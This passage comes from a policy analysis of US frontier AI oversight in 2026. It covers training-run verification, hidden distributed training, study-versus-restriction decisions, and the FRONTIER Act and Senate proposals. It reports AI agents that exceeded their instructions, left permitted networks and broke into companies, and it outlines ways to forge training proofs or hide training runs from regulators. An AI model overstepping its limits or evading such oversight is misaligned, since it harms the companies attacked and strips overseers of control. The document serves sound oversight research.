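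The verifier can repeat only part of the run. If the run has 1,000 equal intervals, repeating ten of them takes 1% of the original computation. If the developer had falsified 30% of the intervals, a random choice of ten would include a false one 97% of the time. If it had falsified only 1%, the chance would be about 10%. The method is therefore much better at detecting extensive falsification than at detecting a few secret training examples, which may be enough to teach a model a hidden behaviour.

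The small difference allowed in the last step is also a weakness. An earlier method, called proof-of-learning, relied mainly on repeating parts of the training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang and colleagues, including some of the method's inventors, showed how to forge its proofs with little computation. They concluded that nobody could prove such a method secure without a better understanding of how neural networks learn. The newer method's seed and data test make known forgeries harder, but they do not mathematically guarantee that a proof is genuine.

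No frontier developer appears to have given a regulator a proof of this kind, and the published experiments used far smaller models. Repeating even a short interval of a frontier training run could require thousands of the same chips and the developer's own software. Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model generates much of its own training data, and the verifier would need every answer, score and version of the grader. A regulator could reasonably try the method now on the pre-training of a small open model. Applying it to a complete frontier model is still a research project, but the records it requires would also be useful in an ordinary investigation.

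### Could a developer hide a whole training run?

A developer could give a valid proof for one model and say nothing about another. Frontier training usually takes place in large data centres, which officials can find by their power use and on satellite images. In May 2026, Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, investigated whether a developer could avoid detection by splitting training across many small sites.

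Rahman simulated a method in which sites train copies of the model separately and exchange compressed updates only occasionally, so an ordinary internet connection is fast enough. In the main scenarios, each site had no more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the limit above which one proposed international agreement would require registration. The developer had up to about two years.

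| Size of run, adjusted for losses from dividing it | Sites | Cost of hardware | Efficient single-site run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25, the EU's threshold | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26, California's threshold | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last figure in the first row is higher than 10^24 because that row is slightly above its target. In the third row, the developer would spend $3.8 billion on a model that it could have matched with about a fifth as much computing at one efficient site. This is mainly because small sites have too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient.

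The estimate for the largest run is also the least certain. The biggest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of California's threshold. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. The simulation assumes that the developer has enough good data, which may not be true for the largest runs. The conclusion about the EU's threshold is more convincing, because reaching that threshold requires only 34 sites.

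Rahman writes that a developer could evade the EU's and California's rules in this way, but neither jurisdiction currently requires companies to register their computing clusters. A developer willing to break the law could use an ordinary data centre and not report the run. The study is more useful as a warning to governments that plan to enforce limits by registering large clusters.

Monitoring internet traffic would do little to reveal a hidden training run, because the sites could encrypt their updates and send less data than an average American household connection can carry. Rahman instead recommends registering chips, inspecting suspected sites at short notice and counting a cluster's memory as well as its computing power. The memory rule would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10^25 operations by roughly half, and the developer would need about five times as many sites to train a model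 of the same quality. Whistleblowers would also become more useful, because hundreds of sites need many people to install and repair equipment.

A frontier developer would find it especially hard to hide a $3.8 billion purchase from its accountants and investors. A secret round of post-training would be much easier to hide, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are easier to split among sites and can take far less computing. A chip registry would probably not reveal this training. Officials would have a better chance of finding it by comparing the fingerprint of the model in use with that of the last checkpoint the developer declared.

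## Choosing between study and rules, and combining them

An authority that suspects a fault in a model has to decide whether to investigate first or restrict the model first. The table compares what each tool can reveal, how long it takes, what it costs and what the authority can do afterwards. It assumes that officials use each tool well, but they often have not. For example, published accounts of the questions that the FTC and the European Commission sent in 2026 do not mention rewards.

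| Tool | Pre-training | Post-training | Safeguards | Internal deployment | Speed | Cost | What the authority can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC demand | Detailed records | Detailed records, including from contractors | Detailed records | Detailed records, if relevant to a possible violation | Weeks for documents, years for a case | Low for the agency, moderate for the company | Take testimony, sue or settle |
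| Commission request | Detailed records | Detailed records, from the provider only | Detailed records | Disputed before release | Weeks | Low for the Commission, moderate for the company | Evaluate the model, order changes or withdrawal, fine the provider |
| Regular disclosure | Data sources in outline | Almost nothing on rewards | Summary | Confidential summary of risks | Hours or days after an incident, otherwise quarterly or at release | Low | Ask further questions, penalise false or missing reports |
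| Audit | Whatever the contract or law covers | Same | Same | Same | Days to months | Moderate to high | Nothing, unless a law attaches a consequence |
| Government test | Very little | The behaviour, but not its cause | How well they work | Only with access to unreleased models | Days to weeks | Moderate, and needs expert staff | Nothing, unless a law attaches a consequence |
| Licensing | Detailed records before release | Detailed records before release | Detailed records and test results | Only if the law covers it | Weeks to months for each version | High for both sides | Approve, refuse or set conditions |
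| Suspension or withdrawal | Nothing | Nothing | Very little | Nothing | Hours | Low for officials, high for customers | Investigate while the model is offline |
| State lawsuit | Records relevant to the claims | Same | Same | Same | Years | High | Ask a court for penalties or an order |

Suspension is the quickest way to stop a model, but officials learn almost nothing about the model from it. Licensing is the only tool in the table that gives officials both detailed training records and the power to hold a model back before release. It is also the hardest to set up, because it requires a new law and staff who can judge the records. Without licensing, an authority has to combine several tools, and in the United States different agencies hold them. The FTC can demand training records but cannot quickly take a model offline. The Commerce Department has taken models offline without showing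 that it knew much about them.

### Did reinforcement learning teach a model to exceed its instructions?

This is the question that the break-ins of 2026 left open. To answer it, an investigator would look at many attempts by the model at the same practice task during reinforcement learning, and compare the scores:

gap = average score when the model exceeded its instructions − average score when it did not

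Suppose the model made 1,000 attempts at a hacking exercise and left the permitted network in 50 of them. It earned the reward in 40 of those 50 attempts (80%), but in only 285 of the other 950 (30%). Because of this gap of 50 percentage points, training on the task would tend to make the model leave the network more often. If many tasks had a similar gap, and the model overstepped its limits more often after reinforcement learning than before, that would be strong evidence that the rewards were responsible.

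It would not be proof, because the model might have learned to overstep from written examples, or reinforcement learning might only have made it skilled enough to succeed at something it would always have tried. The developer could test this by retraining an earlier checkpoint with a penalty for overstepping, but an outsider would rarely have the computing power.

Government testers can establish that the model oversteps, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra. If the developer also gives them the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, they can find out whether the overstepping increased during that stage. They would still need the scored attempts to calculate the gap. Regular disclosure would help even less, because no current law requires developers to report rewards.

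A precise one-off demand could obtain the scored attempts within weeks. Unlike the Commission, the FTC also has the power to ask the contractors who built the practice tasks whether they had defined the limits of the permitted network. Discovery in Iowa's lawsuit against OpenAI could produce the same records, though probably much later.

Once the authority has the records, an audit may be the best way to interpret them, because the auditor can calculate the gap on the developer's computers and ask its engineers about odd results. Apollo Research is already studying a closely related question at OpenAI.

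A licence applicant would have to supply the scored attempts before release, but that would have been too late for the break-ins during testing.

Suspension would stop further harm but could make the question harder to answer, as happened when OpenAI encrypted the main model from the Hugging Face breach. A suspension order should therefore require the developer to keep the model, its checkpoints and its scored attempts, and to let investigators run the model in a sealed environment.

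An authority with all these powers could take away the model's internet access on the first day, test its checkpoints during the first week, and then demand the scored attempts for the tasks most like the incident. It still might not find a clear cause. Anthropic had all its own records and found no single cause in training for the biased reasoning behind its incidents. Officials should decide in advance what a developer has to show to get the model's internet access back if nobody can find the cause.

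### When a study is worth its cost

Suppose officials think that a new model has a 0.1 probability of being unsafe. Society would lose 100 units if an unsafe model were released and 5 if a safe one were restricted, because people would go without its benefits. A study costs 1 unit, catches 80% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Officials restrict any model the study flags. If release waits for the result, society loses another 0.5 units from the delay.

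| Choice | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release without a study | 0.1 × 100 | 10 |
| Restrict without a study | 0.9 × 5 | 4.5 |
| Study while release waits | 1 + 0.5 + (0.1 × 0.2 × 100) + (0.9 × 0.1 × 5) | 3.95 |
| Study while the model is on sale, with a fifth of the harm coming first | 1 + (0.1 × 0.2 × 100) + (0.9 × 0.1 × 5) + (0.1 × 0.8 × 20) | 5.05 |
| Study while release waits, but catch only half of unsafe models | 1 + 0.5 + (0.1 × 0.5 × 100) + (0.9 × 0.1 × 5) | 6.95 |

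In the fourth row, the last term is the harm that unsafe models do before the study catches them. The study beats immediate restriction only if it is accurate and people have little exposure to the model before it ends. With these numbers, a study that delays release has to catch about 75% of unsafe models to be worthwhile. If the model stays on sale during the study, an 80% catch rate is enough only when less than about 13% of the harm occurs before the study ends.

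The best choice also depends on how likely officials thought it was, before any study, that the model is dangerous. If a study catches 80% of dangerous models and release is on hold while it runs, studying the model has the lowest expected loss when the probability of danger is between about 2.5% and 12%. Below that range it is better to release the model without a study, and above it to restrict the model at once.

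The third row, which has the lowest cost, combines study with rules. This requires someone with the power to delay the release, and to restrict the model if the study flags it. If an authority could study a model but not restrict it, the average cost would be 11 (10 for the harm and 1 for the study), unless the developer acted on the findings voluntarily or the findings led to a lawsuit.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real catch rate for frontier models. The experiments with planted faults suggest that 80% would be optimistic for a model that hides its faults, although they did not measure how often an audit correctly judges a model unsafe. But the example leaves out two benefits of study. An investigator who finds the cause may be able to tell the developer how to fix the model, so the restriction can end, and the findings may help with later models.

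### The arguments over sequence

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Governor Newsom's expert group published in June 2025, makes a strong case for gathering evidence first. It recommends public transparency, incident reporting, outside assessment and protection for whistleblowers. It counts simulations, expert modelling and the history of other industries as evidence, so it does not recommend waiting for a disaster, and it warns that the chance to set good rules might not last. It also discusses tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about the harm from smoking. That history better supports demanding internal records early than delaying rules.

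Supporters of precaution reply that some harms are too large to risk while officials are still learning. The decision example supports them when the harm is extreme. If releasing an unsafe model cost 1,000 units instead of 100, the average cost of studying first would rise to 21.95, even if release were on hold during the study, while restriction would still cost 4.5. Studying first would be better than restriction only if the study detected more than 97% of unsafe models. Nobody has shown that an audit of a frontier model comes close to that detection rate.

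Some proposals inside and outside Congress follow this reasoning. A bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A campaign group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, and its director told the Associated Press that this would give Congress time to write good laws. A halt would at least allow officials to study the models that already exist.

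Precautionary reasoning can justify restricting almost anything if someone imagines a large enough harm. Restriction can be dangerous too, for example if it delays a model that would have found flaws in hospital software. A precautionary rule therefore needs a minimum standard of evidence and an expiry date that requires officials to gather more evidence to keep the rule in force.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate the company instead of the model avoids part of this dispute. They suggest that a company's spending on AI research and development should trigger regulation. If an agent later exceeded its instructions, officials would already know who designed the rewards and where to find the scored attempts, so they could study the case faster and more accurately. But spending is a crude measure of danger, and a small company could distil a dangerous model cheaply enough to fall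 outside the law.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha and ten co-authors examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, asking whether each was technically possible and whether government had the staff to run it. They warned of two common failures. A tool may not suit the harm that prompted it, or it may serve one public value while harming another. The question about rewards illustrates the first, because a register of developers would not answer it. Licensing can produce the second if it improves safety but protects large companies from competition.

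Guha and colleagues wrote before any state had a frontier AI law and before AI agents had broken into other companies, so their doubts about rushing to regulate carry less weight now. Their test of feasibility is still useful, especially for bills that give large new duties to a small office.

### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the most detailed attempt to combine the two approaches. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Its duties increase with the developer's size.

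| Tier | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Also a safety framework, registration, an annual compliance audit and quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use |
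| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The FRONTIER Act's top tier would contain roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis that calls the proposal a "visibility bill at heart" backed by tough enforcement. The Act's spending thresholds are close to those Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says the thresholds spare smaller companies from unnecessary rules (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

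The verification organisations would solve some of the problems METR had at OpenAI. They could see unredacted records, question staff and inspect systems, to the extent their assessment reasonably required. They would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so the developer could not rewrite it first. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could order an extra assessment after an incident or a major change to a model.

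That would be a good way to investigate whether reinforcement learning had taught a model to overstep. But the bill does not name reward models or scored answers, so a developer could argue that they were not reasonably necessary. The Under Secretary could prevent this by listing them in the rules for assessments.

The bill also defines incidents more broadly than California's law does. It includes "loss of control" of a model even if nobody dies or is injured, and gives developers 72 hours to report. The Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable, but because the bill does not define "loss of control", OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control of agents it was able to switch off.

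If a verification organisation decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, sale or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only after making a fresh finding. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must justify the order. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers versions the developer makes by retraining the model, even with a quick round of reinforcement learning.

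This is close to the best choice in the decision example, because the model stays off the market while officials study it. The time limits also address one of the main complaints about June's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that it had no end date. This procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

The threshold is high, though, because the bill defines a catastrophe by the same casualty and damage figures as California's law. An agent that repeatedly broke into small companies might never reach it, so an authority would need other powers to deal with such an agent.

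The standard for ordinary assessments could be too lenient, because it requires a developer to reduce catastrophic risk only enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it. If a model had expected benefits of $10 billion and a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, the expected damage would be $5 billion, and the model could pass. The victims might not be the people who received the benefits. A separate limit on the probability of the worst outcomes would protect them better.

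Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that licensing verifiers is better than writing technical standards into law, because verifiers can adapt as models and best practices change. This is persuasive, since there is no settled test yet for whether an agent is safe. But the developer hires the verifier, and the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The main check on a careless verifier would be the loss of its licence, so the scheme depends heavily on the office that grants the licences.

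*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the many tasks that office would have, including writing several sets of rules, licensing verifiers and reviewing every incident report. The bill's fees would cover only the cost of the register, and the sponsors' summary mentions no other funding. An earlier draft from June would have given the Commerce Department's testing centre $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

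The assessments would also be slow to start. If the bill became law in January 2027 and the office met its 180-day deadline for writing rules, it might license a verifier in July 2027. The largest developers would have another year to hire one, and the first report could come six months later, in January 2029, when the models that prompted the bill would probably be obsolete.

The bill has moved slowly too. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only its introduction and its referral to two committees in July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to Saxena. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan was instead reworking the bill in November and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. She wants to expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems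 that help build their successors. The current bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### The Senate talks and Cantwell's plan

Senators have discussed a less prescriptive design, a duty of care that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they had done so, and could send government auditors to test the models. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the majority leader, John Thune, was discussing the idea with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in September. WLRN describes their work as a revision of a bill that Thune and Klobuchar first introduced in 2023.

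Reuters could not find out what the senators would count as "reasonable". American courts sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent:

cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

In the decision example, studying the model before release costs 1.95, including the delay and the false alarms, and reduces the expected harm from 10 to 2. A developer that skipped the study would save 1.95 but increase the expected harm to others by 8, which is hard to call reasonable. In a real case, the two sides would argue about the probability, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's records, so the power to demand proof is essential to the duty of care.

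A general duty adapts easily to new techniques and would cover a flawed reward even if it never mentioned rewards. But developers would not know exactly what it required until officials or courts had applied it several times. This uncertainty could lead careful companies to spend too much on safety and careless ones to take risks.

The senators were also considering giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a model, and had not decided how much power officials would have. If officials had to win in court first, developers would have more protection than under the FRONTIER Act, where the order comes before the hearing. But the delay could allow more harm in an emergency, as in the fourth row of the decision example, where a study became worse than immediate restriction when a fifth of the harm came before the study ended.

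The talks had stalled by late September. Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that their committee would not act before the election. Cruz said it could take up a bill only in the short session afterwards, and it does not appear to have done so by early December. In November he said he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

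Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the same committee, who is in line to lead it in January, released her own plan on 9 October. It calls for enforceable federal safety standards, continuous independent testing and strict accountability for developers (Krishnan, 2026, *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI*). According to Crowell & Moring, developers would have to report loss of control over agents, dangerous hacking abilities, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe forms of self-improvement.

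Her list suits the incidents of 2026 better than California's definition does, because it focuses on the failure itself rather than on how many people it hurt. She also wants federal agencies to lead the testing, with help from the national laboratories and experts on hacking, biological threats and nuclear security (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). Public testers would not depend on a developer for their income, but the government's testing centre would need far more money and staff. Her plan is still a framework, and Congress has not voted on it.

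| Plan | How officials would learn about a model | Power over the model | Effect on state law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Reports, audits and licensed verifiers | Commerce can suspend it for limited periods | Blocks state rules on the same subjects | In committee |
| Trahan's revision | The same, with wider incident reports and audits of self-improvement | Not yet clear | Blocks only weaker state rules | In preparation |
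| Senate duty of care | Proof on request and government tests | Possible block, with a role for courts | Would block some state laws on model risks | Talks stalled in September |
| Cantwell's plan | Continuous tests and incident reports | Enforceable safety standards | Unsettled | Framework only |

*The path for federal frontier AI governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also argues for combining study and rules. The group wants evaluation to continue after release, independent checks on whether developers meet the standards, and a clear procedure for pausing or prohibiting a dangerous model. The decision example supports this, since a study has little value unless someone can act on the result.

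### What would happen to state law

The dispute over pre-emption, meaning whether a federal law should override state AI laws, may be harder to settle than the choice of tools. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to pass pre-emption through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

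President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and the effort had stalled by June 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported.

The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked for three years state laws on how companies develop models. The FRONTIER Act as introduced is narrower in subject, and would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Its sponsors name the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The word "new" could lead to litigation over duties that states have already imposed.

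Other state laws would survive the bill. California's training-data law, AB 2013, appears to fall outside the clause because it does not deal with catastrophic risk, so a regulator could still use the summaries it requires. The states' consumer-protection claims against OpenAI should also survive, because the bill preserves laws that apply to businesses generally.

Recent state work on auditing is more vulnerable. Newsom has signed later versions of SB 813 and AB 1405. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by 1 January 2028, organisations to assess frontier models, and AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors a year later. The FRONTIER Act could block much of SB 813. It could also stop California from adopting the broader incident definition that Newsom's advisers proposed in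 the autumn.

Supporters of a single standard have a reasonable case. A developer trains one model for the whole country, and writing slightly different reports for each state would cost money without making that model safer. Representative Scott Peters supports the FRONTIER Act partly to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork". The case is stronger for forms and deadlines than for the substance of the rules, because states can correct a bad definition faster than Congress can and can learn from each other's mistakes.

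Trahan's revision would set a federal minimum and let states go further. A state could require developers to report near-misses, or to supply scored answers after an incident, even if Congress required neither. Developers would lose the single standard in the original bill, which may be why Obernolte has not agreed to the change.

The timing of pre-emption matters as much as its scope. If state duties ended on the day Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, developers could go a year with no legal duty to publish a safety framework, because the federal duty would not yet have begun. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one starts.

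Opposition comes from both parties. Ted Lieu and other Democrats who lead a House commission on AI said that the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The conservative Republican Chip Roy called pre-emption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Cantwell said in March that she was "committed" to a federal standard (AI & Tech Brief, *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework*, 2026), but such a standard could either set a minimum for the states or replace their laws. On 4 December, the Associated Press reported that lawmakers still had not agreed on the issue.

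The new Democratic majorities will not be enough to settle it. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI, and overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. In the meantime, developers will have to follow the state laws.
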